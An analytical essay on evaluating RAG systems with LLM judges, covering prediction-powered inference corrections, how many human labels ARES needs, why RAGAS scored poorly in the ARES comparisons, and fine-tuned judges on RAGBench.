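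### Correcting the average with PPI

A judge trained on synthetic examples may still be too lenient or too strict with real outputs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measures the judge's average error on labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's average on a much larger unlabelled set:

θ = (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) · Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

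The first sum covers the N unlabelled outputs and the second covers the n labelled ones. f(x) is the judge's label for an output and y is the human label. The 95% confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 · √(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ²(f − y) is the variance of the judge's errors and σ²(f) is the variance of its labels.

Suppose Orange's judge marks 2,400 of 3,000 unlabelled contexts as relevant, or 80%. People have labelled another 300 contexts, with these results:

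| | People: relevant | People: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: relevant | 213 | 33 |
| Judge: not relevant | 12 | 42 |

On these 300, the judge marks 246 contexts as relevant (82%) and people mark 225 (75%), so the judge's rate is 7 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 80% − 7% = 73%.

The judge is wrong on 45 of the 300, so the variance of its errors is 45/300 − 0.07², or 0.145. The variance of its labels on the unlabelled set is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.145/300 + 0.16/3,000), or 4.5 points. The interval runs from 68.5% to 77.5%, which excludes the judge's uncorrected 80%.

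The 300 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 75% with a margin of 4.9 points, so a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has narrowed the interval by less than a tenth. A bad judge would widen the interval. For example, if the judge labeled each context by coin toss, the margin would be 7.7 points.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by automatically choosing a weight, λ. The estimate becomes λ times the PPI estimate plus (1 − λ) times the human average, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0. In the Orange example, the best λ is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 73.8% and reduces the margin to 4.1 points.

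PPI's formulas also work for a prompted judge, and its scores don't have to be yes or no. If the RAGAS context relevance score averaged 0.25 on contexts that people found relevant 75% of the time, PPI would add 0.50 to the average. The confidence interval would be valid regardless, but it would be narrow only if the score correlated with the human labels. PPI is therefore a reason to collect human labels, not to train a judge.

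The correction can make a weak judge look better than it is. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested faithfulness on conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, where people had found 45.8% of the answers faithful. ARES estimated 47.8%, although its judge was right on only 62.5% of individual answers. But ARES had 200 human labels, and even without a judge, the average of 200 randomly chosen labels would typically be off by only about 3 points.

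PPI also assumes that the judge is independent of the labelled outputs, and ARES breaks this assumption slightly by using the same labels to decide when to stop training. The judge may then score slightly better on those outputs than on new ones. The effect is probably small, because ARES uses the labels only to choose between a few versions of the judge, and a developer can avoid it by using separate labels for each purpose. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) addresses the harder case where the labelled data also train the predictor. Its method gave narrower intervals than setting aside half the labels for training and using ordinary PPI on the rest.

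### How many labels does ARES need?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ranked their nine mock systems using 25 to 400 human labels. The table shows Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings and the true ranking.

| Test | 25 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | 150 labels | 200 labels | 300 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, context relevance | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
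| Natural Questions, answer relevance | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MultiRC, context relevance | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| MultiRC, answer relevance | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| ReCoRD, context relevance | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ReCoRD, answer relevance | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

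There are 36 pairs of systems, so a tau of 0.72 means five pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.44 means ten. Differences of a single pair mean little. For example, with 300 labels, context relevance on Natural Questions has a tau of 0.89 here but 0.94 in the paper's main results.

The paper concludes that ARES needs at least 150 labels, but that minimum seems too low by the paper's own standard. It counts a tau above 0.9 as successful, and ARES reached that in only one of the six tests with 150 labels, two with 300 and four with 400. The package documentation allows as few as 50 labels, though it describes several hundred as ideal. With 50 labels, the tau for context relevance was between 0.44 and 0.61.

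The researchers also tried replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4, so that people would only have to write a few examples for its prompt. Tau stayed at 1.0 for answer relevance on Natural Questions but fell by 0.05 to 0.17 in the other five tests. PPI corrects the judge towards whatever labels it gets, so with GPT-4's labels the confidence interval is for the share of outputs that GPT-4 would approve, rather than the share that people would. If GPT-4 is too lenient, the corrected score will be too high, and the interval won't account for the error.

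The labelling often requires someone who knows the domain, which in law, medicine or finance means paying a specialist. ARES also needs about 100 GB of disk space and a graphics card with about 32 GB of memory, since a 16 GB card ran out of memory in a test. Generating the synthetic data and training each take several hours on a 32 GB card. The main tests used only English datasets, so Orange would probably have to find other models to write and judge French text.

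### How many labels can a judge save?

A judge is worth the trouble only if it does better than the human labels would on their own. For yes-or-no labels, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no unbiased correction can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. In the Orange example ρ is 0.57, so the 300 labels can never be worth more than about 445, even if the judge grades a million contexts.

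Percentage agreement with people is a poor guide to this limit, because a judge that passes every answer saves no labels even if it often agrees with them. But we can estimate the limit from accuracy if we assume that 80% of contexts are relevant and that the judge is equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant ones. If the judge is right 79.3% of the time, as the ARES judge was for context relevance on Natural Questions, 300 labels can be as useful as up to about 400 would be without the judge. At 92.3%, the judge's accuracy on HotpotQA, they can be as useful as about 780. A more accurate judge can save many more labels, which is a good reason to train one if the training works.

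The paper proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can save at most a factor of two in human labels, but this limit may not apply to ARES. The paper makes an exception for tasks where judging is much easier than the task itself, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Checking whether one passage answers a question is easier than finding that passage among thousands, and FLAN-T5 can write as many training examples as a developer wants, though they may not be close enough to human labels. In the paper's own tests, on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving almost never exceeded a factor of two unless strong models judged a much weaker one. According to the paper, earlier studies that applied PPI to model evaluation, including ARES, rarely gained more than 50% in effective sample size.

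Prompted judges can also save this much labelling. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) extended PPI to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is for the whole query. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) tested the method on shopping searches with 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. The standard error of the share of relevant products in the top four results fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about the same reduction as labelling 48 queries instead of 30.

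The judging cost $946, which is a lot to save 18 labels. Nearly all of that spending was unnecessary, since judging only 3,000 queries gave almost the same standard error and would have cost about $47. Claude 3 Haiku reached 3.86 points on the full set for $79.

Divekar ranked three versions of a live search system using 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. A test on real customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. Without the correction, Claude overrated all three versions so much that their scores were indistinguishable. At the same pace, the 300 labels in the main ARES tests would take six hours, though a passage and an answer take longer to read than a product listing.

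### One set of labels for several systems

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a much larger saving than any of these: ARES needed 78% fewer labels than human grading alone, 300 instead of 1,350. But the human baseline used 150 labels for each of the nine mock systems, whereas ARES used one set of 300 for all nine. Most of the saving came from sharing labels across systems, so a developer grading only one system wouldn't get it.

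Sharing is risky, because PPI assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. That can't be true of nine systems whose share of relevant passages varies from 70% to 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the PPI estimate is biased when the share of correct items differs between the two sets. They instead use a correction from medical testing:

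θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of outputs that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of good outputs it passes (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of bad outputs it rejects (its specificity).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of relevant contexts and rejects 70% of irrelevant ones. In a labelled set where 80% of contexts are relevant, it passes 78% of all contexts, so PPI adds 2 points to every system's score.

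| True share of relevant contexts | Judge's score | After PPI with shared labels | After the correction from medical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
| 80% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 84% | 86% | 90% |

With shared labels, PPI gets only the middle system right and makes the 20-point gap between the best and worst look like 12 points.

Adding the same number to every score also leaves their order unchanged, so some of the ARES results are puzzling. PPI improved the ranking in 8 of the 12 tests on mock systems, by one pair each time, and tau depended heavily on the number of labels. Something else must have differed between the systems, perhaps which labelled examples went into each calculation, but the paper doesn't explain it.

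The correction from medical testing also has a weakness, because it assumes the judge has the same error rates on every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When Fiedler measured the judge's errors on Qwen alone and used them to correct both scores, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

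With the same number of labels split between the two models, PPI++ put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The judge was too inaccurate on Gemma's answers for any of the corrections to work well.

The safest course is to label some outputs from each system, but this uses up the labels quickly. If Orange divided its 300 labels between two systems, the margin on each score would grow from 4.5 to about 6.3 points. With nine systems, it would be about 13 points, too wide to distinguish systems that differ by 2.5.

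Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is corrected, how many labels the correction used and which systems those labels came from. The report should also give a confidence interval and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system. If the judge does badly on these measures, the report should make a weaker claim rather than pick whichever correction gives the best result. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) has a longer checklist of 45 questions, which also covers the judge's exact version, the prompts and models the developers tried before choosing it, and whether the test set included hard cases.

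The estimate from the human labels alone is also worth reporting, because it can be more precise than the estimate from a corrected judge. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, using the labels to correct GPT-4.1 mini could do better than using the labels alone.

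## How much of RAGAS's deficit against ARES comes from its prompts?

When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested both systems on six datasets, ARES labelled 83% of contexts correctly on average and RAGAS only 23%. GPT-3.5, the model RAGAS used, got 75% right when given prompts tailored to each dataset. But this tailored judge also answered a different question from RAGAS and gave its answer in a different form, and these differences probably account for more of its lead over RAGAS than the tailoring does.

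### The test on mock systems

Four of the datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia) use Wikipedia passages. ReCoRD uses news articles, and MultiRC mixes seven kinds of text, including fiction, school science and writing on law. The test therefore covered mostly general knowledge and included nothing as specialised as a telecoms standard or a surgical note.

The researchers built nine mock systems for each dataset, with true success rates from 70% to 90%. The good examples came unaltered from the dataset. For the bad ones, the researchers swapped in a passage or an answer from elsewhere in the same document or from a random document. They left out faithfulness because these datasets have no answers labelled by people as hallucinated.

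Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran version 0.0.18 of RAGAS. Their tailored judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, prompted with eight demonstrations and slightly different wording for claims and conversations. In the first version of the ARES paper, they explain that GPT-4 would have cost too much because each dataset had tens of thousands of items.

These are the results for context relevance. The last row averages the six datasets.

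| Dataset | RAGAS accuracy | Tailored GPT-3.5 accuracy | ARES accuracy | RAGAS tau | Tailored GPT-3.5 tau | ARES tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 31.4% | 73.8% | 79.3% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 17.2% | 75.3% | 92.3% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 36.4% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| FEVER | 23.7% | 60.4% | 88.4% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| MultiRC | 16.1% | 72.4% | 85.8% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
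| ReCoRD | 15.0% | 81.0% | 67.8% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average | 23.3% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The results for answer relevance look quite different.

| Dataset | RAGAS accuracy | Tailored GPT-3.5 accuracy | ARES accuracy | RAGAS tau | Tailored GPT-3.5 tau | ARES tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.2% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | 76.0% | 71.6% | 81.3% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
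| Wizard of Wikipedia | 77.8% | 85.2% | 96.1% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| FEVER | 69.2% | 59.6% | 78.5% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MultiRC | 75.0% | 60.3% | 82.7% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ReCoRD | 72.8% | 65.8% | 92.3% | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Average | 73.7% | 73.0% | 88.0% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

ARES ranked the systems more accurately than RAGAS in nine of the twelve tests and equally well in one. RAGAS did better on context relevance for ReCoRD and answer relevance for MultiRC, ordering one more pair of systems correctly each time.

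The paper gives two figures for ARES's average lead in accuracy on context relevance, 59.3 points in the introduction and 59.9 in the results. The lead calculated from its table is 59.92 points. The first version's introduction had 59.29, so the lower figure probably comes from swapping two digits. Sharma repeats it as a lead of "up to" 59.3 points, although it is an average and the largest lead, on HotpotQA, was 75.1 points. The paper also puts ARES's lead in average tau on context relevance at 0.065, but its table gives 0.055.

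### A judge that never reads the passage

On average, 80% of the items in the nine mock systems are good. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore be right about 80% of the time, and one that always answered "no" about 20%. On context relevance, always answering "yes" would make up 57 of the 60 points by which RAGAS trails ARES.

The tailored GPT-3.5 judge did worse than this program on both qualities. ARES beat the program by 3 points on context relevance and 8 points on answer relevance, but on ReCoRD, ARES's context judge scored 12 points lower than the program. RAGAS's 23% on context relevance is close to what a program that always answers "no" would get.

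As in the *ragR* test, measuring accuracy on mostly good items favours a lenient judge. It would be fairer to average a judge's accuracy on good items and its accuracy on bad items, which gives 50% for both of the programs that ignore the text. The paper doesn't report the two accuracies separately.

The always-"yes" program would be useless for ranking because it would give every system the same score. RAGAS ranked the systems well, so it must have detected real differences between good and bad passages, which makes its 23% look odd.

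### How a good passage can fail

RAGAS's context relevance score is a share of sentences, while the mock systems have yes-or-no labels. Calculating an accuracy requires converting the share into a "yes" or a "no", and the ARES paper doesn't give the rule for doing this. The ARES package's documentation has commands for scoring with a trained judge or a prompted GPT model, but none for RAGAS. Readers can therefore only infer the rule, and a cut-off of 0.5 is the obvious guess.

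The four labelled examples in the ARES paper are enough to show what such a cut-off would do. The table assumes a judge that extracts exactly the sentences a reader would need.

| Question | Sentences needed | Share | Label in the dataset | Label with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can a ball at rest have energy of position? | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | Relevant | Not relevant |
| Who has "a Jimmy Stewart-like quality" of trust? | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Relevant | Relevant |
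| Where did a film's murderer live before two killings? | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | Relevant | Not relevant |
| Which 2006 film was about Pushkin's death? | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | Not relevant | Not relevant |

The cut-off rejected two of the three relevant passages. (In the third example, a stray full stop after "Puget Sound" might make software count five sentences, which would lower the share to 0.20.) All four labels would be right if one useful sentence were enough for a "yes". Changing the demonstrations would not fix the labels, because the judge had already extracted the sentences correctly.

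The Ericsson study gives some independent support. When Roychowdhury and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, context relevance averaged only 0.18 when the retriever had found the right section, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With that average and spread, a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected at least 72% of the right sections, however the scores were distributed. Sections of a telecoms standard are probably longer than most of the passages in the ARES test, which would lower their scores, but many Wikipedia passages also have one useful sentence among several others.

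### The cut-off can't be the whole story

On three of the datasets, RAGAS scored below the 20% that always answering "no" would get. ReCoRD is the clearest case. Suppose the test had 1,000 items, 800 of them relevant, and RAGAS labelled 150 correctly. Even if all 150 were irrelevant passages that it rejected, it would have accepted the other 50 irrelevant passages and none of the relevant ones. If some of the 150 were relevant passages instead, it would have accepted even more irrelevant ones:

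| Relevant passages accepted | Irrelevant passages accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 of 800 (0%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| 50 of 800 (6%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 150 of 800 (19%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

In every case, an irrelevant passage was more likely to get a "yes" than a relevant one. Averaging these labels would rank the systems backwards and give a negative tau, but RAGAS's tau on ReCoRD was 0.89.

So the accuracy and the tau can come from the same labels only if at least 85% of the items used for the accuracy were relevant. The researchers most likely ranked the systems by RAGAS's original fractions and used some converted version only for the accuracy. In that case the 23% depends as much on the conversion as on RAGAS.

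The conversion method is harder to determine. Perhaps the researchers counted a score as correct only if it matched the label exactly. A score of 0.4 would then be wrong for any passage, and the accuracy could easily fall below 20%. But answer relevance is an average cosine similarity, which is rarely exactly 1, so its accuracy under this rule would be close to zero rather than 74%. A cut-off of 0.5 doesn't fit answer relevance very well either. In Ericsson's test with GPT-3.5, answer relevance averaged 0.88 with the right section and 0.83 with the wrong one, with standard deviations below 0.1. If scores were similar here, nearly every answer would pass, and accuracy on the mock systems would be about 80%, but RAGAS scored below that on all six datasets.

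Another possibility is that the reported accuracies are RAGAS's average scores. Values from 15% to 36% would be normal for a share of sentences, and values from 69% to 78% would be plausible for similarities between questions. The first version of the ARES paper counts against this, because it calls the measure "micro-F1 (prediction accuracy)". Micro-F1 is the same as accuracy for yes-or-no labels, but it needs a definite label for each item.

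Choosing between the explanations would require the code that produced these figures. But under any of them, GPT-3.5 didn't necessarily misread 77% of the passages, though a reader would naturally take the result that way.

The metric was also changing at the time. According to the release notes, Es and colleagues renamed "context_relevancy" to "context_precision" in version 0.0.16, fixed a bug in it in version 0.0.18, and added a metric based on average precision in version 0.0.19. The ARES test therefore probably used the old share-of-sentences metric under its new name. The context relevance metric in *Nvidia Metrics*, a page of Ragas' newer documentation, no longer divides by the number of sentences. Two prompts each rate the whole context, with 2 for "fully relevant", and the score is the average of the two ratings after each is divided by 2.

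### Did tailoring improve the rankings?

Rankings avoid the cut-off problem because RAGAS's fractions can be compared directly. Each dataset has 36 pairs of mock systems, or 216 pairs across all six. The table converts the tau values into the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order, and includes the baseline of 150 human labels per system.

| Method | Context relevance | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
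| 150 human labels per system | 21 | 15 |
| RAGAS | 14 | 23 |
| Tailored GPT-3.5, with PPI | 19 | 11 |
| ARES judge, without PPI | 13 | 12 |
| ARES judge, with PPI | 8 | 9 |

On context relevance, tailored GPT-3.5 ranked the systems worse than RAGAS did, even with PPI and 300 human labels. Most of the difference comes from HotpotQA, where GPT-3.5 got six pairs wrong and RAGAS got one. This result would be hard to explain if generic demonstrations were the main reason for RAGAS's trouble with context relevance.

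RAGAS also did better than the human labels here, but a sample of 150 is too small to reliably separate neighbouring systems, which differ by only 2.5 points. Even with perfect labels, sampling error would put about 22 of the 216 pairs in the wrong order.

The researchers applied PPI to ARES and to the tailored judge but not to RAGAS. This affects the rankings but not the accuracies, because PPI corrects averages and doesn't change individual labels. The fairest comparison with RAGAS is the ARES judge without PPI, which made 13 errors on context relevance to RAGAS's 14. A judge trained separately on each dataset ranked only one more pair correctly, out of 216, than a prompt with fixed demonstrations. PPI accounts for the other five pairs of ARES's lead.

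On answer relevance, tailored GPT-3.5 made 12 fewer ranking errors than RAGAS. The entire difference comes from FEVER and ReCoRD, where RAGAS made 17 of its 23 errors. On the other four datasets, RAGAS and the tailored judge each made six errors in total.

In both datasets the input is a statement, and RAGAS's method of guessing the input from the answer is poorly suited to statements. On ReCoRD, the answer is only a name, which is little help in guessing the sentence it is missing from. Short answers alone don't explain the failure, because Natural Questions and HotpotQA also have short answers and RAGAS ranked systems well on both.

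The tailored judge received the input, the passage and the answer together, so it didn't have to infer any of them. A generic prompt could include the same three texts. ReCoRD is a useful case because its prompt had the same instructions as the ordinary question datasets, and only the demonstrations were specific to it. The tailored judge still made only one error on ReCoRD, while RAGAS made ten. The demonstrations may have helped, but having the input probably helped more.

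### Tailoring and the accuracy of answer relevance

On answer relevance, the tailored judge's average accuracy was 0.7 points lower than RAGAS's. It was 24 points better on Natural Questions and 7 points better on Wizard of Wikipedia, but worse on the other four datasets, including by 15 points on MultiRC.

The tailored judge labelled no more answers correctly than RAGAS, which is surprising because the definition in its prompt suited the test better. Most of the bad answers in the mock systems are wrong, and the prompt told GPT-3.5 to accept only correct information from the document, whereas RAGAS doesn't check whether an answer is true. The tailored judge was also given the passage and eight examples from the dataset.

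There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. RAGAS's accuracy again depends on an unknown conversion. Also, because 80% of the answers were good, a judge that was too strict would have much lower accuracy even if it distinguished good answers from bad ones fairly well. The tailored judge's good rankings suggest that this happened. On ReCoRD, its tau was 0.94 even though its accuracy was only 65.8%.

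ARES averaged 88.0% on answer relevance, 15 points above the tailored judge. Both judges received the same three texts, so a lack of demonstrations from the right dataset doesn't explain the difference. ARES was trained on thousands of examples, compared with the tailored judge's eight demonstrations, and its training data included wrong answers made in much the same way as those in the test. It may have learned how the test's bad answers differ from its good ones, which would help less in judging a real system's mistakes.

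### Ten working systems

The researchers also tested the judges on real RAG systems. They combined three retrievers (BM25, which matches words, and two methods based on embeddings) with three generators (MPT-7b-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4), and added an older system from Facebook to make ten systems. Each system retrieved one passage per question. The table shows the results averaged across Natural Questions, Wizard of Wikipedia and FEVER.

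| | RAGAS | Tailored GPT-3.5 | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context relevance, accuracy | 33.9% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| Context relevance, tau | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Answer relevance, accuracy | 74.7% | 76.4% | 88.5% |
| Answer relevance, tau | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

This test is stronger evidence for ARES than the mock systems are. ARES led RAGAS by 0.15 in tau on both context relevance and answer relevance. Part of that lead remained without PPI, when the ARES judge's tau averaged 0.85 for context relevance and 0.94 for answer relevance. But the test gives less support than the mock systems do for tailoring prompts. With demonstrations from each dataset and with PPI, GPT-3.5 ranked the systems no better than RAGAS on context relevance and barely better on answer relevance.

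The rankings hold less information than ten systems would suggest, because context relevance depends on the retriever, not the generator, and there were only four retrievers. Each of the three main retrievers appears in three systems, so a judge that put two retrievers in the wrong order would get up to nine pairs of systems wrong. With three datasets, a few such mistakes could produce a difference of 0.15.

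The definition used in the answer relevance test also favoured ARES. An answer counted as correct if it contained the dataset's own answer. This measures whether the answer is true, or at least uses the expected words, and RAGAS's answer relevance isn't meant to measure either.

ARES has a clearer advantage for a developer who wants to know how good a system is, not just whether it beats another. Its confidence intervals contained the true success rate more than 95% of the time, and their average width was 7.4 points for context relevance and 6.1 points for answer relevance. RAGAS's raw share of sentences isn't an estimate of the success rate, though applying PPI with the same human labels could turn it into one.

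### Generic prompts also differ from each other

If a generic prompt scores badly, that particular prompt may be at fault. Dilmegani's *RAG Evaluation Tools* compared five tools, each using its default prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. The test had over 1,000 questions designed to be difficult, with five passages for each. Top-1 accuracy is presumably how often a tool gave the right passage its highest score, and random choice would get 20%. The second measure, NDCG@5, is a score for how well a tool ordered all five passages, where 1 is perfect.

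| Tool | Top-1 accuracy | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| W&B Weave | 94.5% | 0.910 |
| TruLens | 91.2% | 0.932 |
| Ragas | 88.8% | 0.930 |
| UpTrain | 83.8% | 0.913 |
| DeepEval | 78.1% | 0.923 |

With the same model and no tailoring to a domain, top-1 accuracy varied by 16 points between generic methods, so the choice of method can evidently matter as much as anything tailoring achieved in the ARES test. Ragas came third on one measure and a close second on the other. Its 88.8% can't be compared directly with the 23% from 2023, because the model was stronger and the metric had probably changed. But choosing the best of five passages doesn't require a cut-off, and without one Ragas looks like an ordinary, fairly good judge.

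### An experiment that would isolate the prompt

The ARES test has no generic judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. With one, it would be possible to separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of asking a different question. A better experiment would use the same model version and the same items throughout, and compare at least these judges:

| Judge | Instructions | Eight demonstrations from | Output |
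|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generic | Other domains | Yes or no |
| B | Generic | The domain under test | Yes or no |
| C | Tailored | Other domains | Yes or no |
| D | Tailored | The domain under test | Yes or no |
| E | RAGAS's extraction prompt | RAGAS's own fixed set | Extracted sentences |

The difference between A and B would measure the effect of demonstrations from the domain, and the difference between A and C would measure the effect of the wording. The researchers could score E twice, once by the share of sentences that are useful and once with a "yes" if any sentence is useful, to find how much the formula worsens its results. All five judges would need the same definition of relevance as the people who labelled the items. For Orange's customers, a relevant passage might be one that is sufficient to answer the question.

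Each set of demonstrations should be drawn at random several times. If two prompts disagree on 15% of items, it takes about 470 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy. At least some of the datasets should be specialised, because a generic prompt is least disadvantaged on Wikipedia.

E's scores would still need to be treated fairly, for example by choosing a cut-off on separate labelled items. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) tested several ways to do this on faithfulness scores from RAGAS, DeepEval and UpTrain. A method that targeted a chosen recall worked reasonably well at a confidence level of 80%, but at higher levels it often set the cut-off at zero, which doesn't separate faithful answers from unfaithful ones. DeepEval's scores were especially difficult. A cut-off that works for one library can therefore fail for another,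 and there is no special reason to use 0.5.

Another option is to avoid choosing a single cut-off. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) faced a similar mismatch between scores from 0 to 1 and yes-or-no human labels for correctness, so it calculated F1 at many cut-offs and averaged the results. That suits scores that should be near 0 or 1, but it would still underrate RAGAS's context relevance, because a good passage with a score of 0.25 fails at most cut-offs. AUROC would be fairer, since it needs no cut-off. The rankings should use PPI for every judge or for none.

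If B clearly beat A in such a test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues would be right that fixed demonstrations are a handicap. I expect the gap between E's two scores to be larger than the gap between A and B, at least on ordinary questions, because in the ARES data the tailored judge's large advantage in accuracy on context relevance disappears when rankings are compared instead.

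## Do fine-tuned judges win elsewhere, and outside their training domain?

Fine-tuned judges have also beaten RAGAS in tests by other research groups. But in most of these tests, the judge had trained on examples very similar to the test examples, and in some of them the answers counted as correct came from GPT-4 with an untailored prompt. When researchers tested fine-tuned judges on new data, some stayed accurate and others rejected almost everything, a difference that a change in subject matter doesn't explain.

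### A small model that learned from GPT-4

The largest of these tests uses RAGBench, a set of 100,000 examples that Friel and colleagues collected from 12 question-answering datasets. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote most of the answers. GPT-4 then marked which sentences of each context were relevant to the question and which sentences of each answer the context supported. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-Large, the same small model that ARES uses, on about 78,000 of the examples and tested it on about 11,000 others.

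The table compares this model with RAGAS, which used GPT-3.5 as its judge. The AUROC columns show how well each judge separated answers with unsupported content from fully supported ones. The error columns show how far each judge's estimate of the share of relevant context was from GPT-4's estimate, as a root mean squared error, so lower is better. The last row averages the 12 datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | AUROC, RAGAS | AUROC, fine-tuned | Relevance error, RAGAS | Relevance error, fine-tuned |
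|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| CovidQA | Biomedical research | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA | General knowledge | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MS Marco | General knowledge | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| HAGRID | General knowledge | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ExpertQA | General knowledge | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| DelucionQA | Car manual | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
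| EManual | Television manual | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| TechQA | Technical support | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| FinQA | Finance | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| TAT-QA | Finance | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| CUAD | Legal contracts | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The fine-tuned model was better at finding unsupported answers on every dataset except DelucionQA. RAGAS did little better than chance on TechQA and PubMedQA. Two other judges that weren't fine-tuned did no better on average. TruLens, a rival library, averaged 0.59, and GPT-3.5 with a single prompt averaged 0.56.

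But the fine-tuned model had a large advantage because, unlike RAGAS, it was trained to predict GPT-4's labels. Its 78,000 training examples came from the same 12 datasets as the test, with answers mostly by the same two models and labels from the same GPT-4 prompt.

GPT-4's prompt was also the same for car manuals, contracts and medical abstracts, which makes GPT-4 an untailored judge. The test uses its verdicts as the correct labels, so it would get a perfect score by definition. GPT-3.5 scored 0.56 with the same prompt. The test therefore shows that a small model can learn to imitate GPT-4 much better than GPT-3.5 does with GPT-4's prompt, but not that fine-tuned judges are better than untailored ones in general.

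Friel and colleagues checked GPT-4 against the existing human annotations of unsupported answers in DelucionQA, and it agreed with them on 93% of the answers. That is encouraging for a prompt not written for car manuals, but a judge that marked every answer as supported would probably have scored at least 80%, because at most about a fifth of the answers in any of the datasets were unsupported. In CUAD only about 1% were unsupported, so the AUROC on that dataset may depend on around five unsupported answers out of 508.

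All three researchers worked at Galileo Technologies, which sells evaluation tools. They had a commercial interest in a trained judge beating a free library, but they published the data and code, so others can check the result.

### Relevance when both sides use the same definition

RAGBench defines context relevance as the share of the context that is useful for answering the question, much as RAGAS originally did. Under this definition, RAGAS came closer to the fine-tuned model. Its average error was only 0.03 higher, and it had the lower error on CovidQA, FinQA, TAT-QA and CUAD.

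Those four datasets cover biomedical research, finance and law. RAGAS also lost on all four general-knowledge datasets. If it misjudged relevance mainly because its demonstrations come from everyday subjects, it should have done best on those and worst on the specialized ones.

TruLens had an average relevance error of 0.65. On FinQA its error was 0.79, compared with 0.06 for RAGAS. This is probably because TruLens gives a passage a high score for containing the answer, even if the reader needs only one sentence in twenty, and not because it misjudged almost every financial report. RAGAS probably lost points in the ARES test for the opposite reason, since the test compared its score, which is a share of sentences, with yes-or-no labels.

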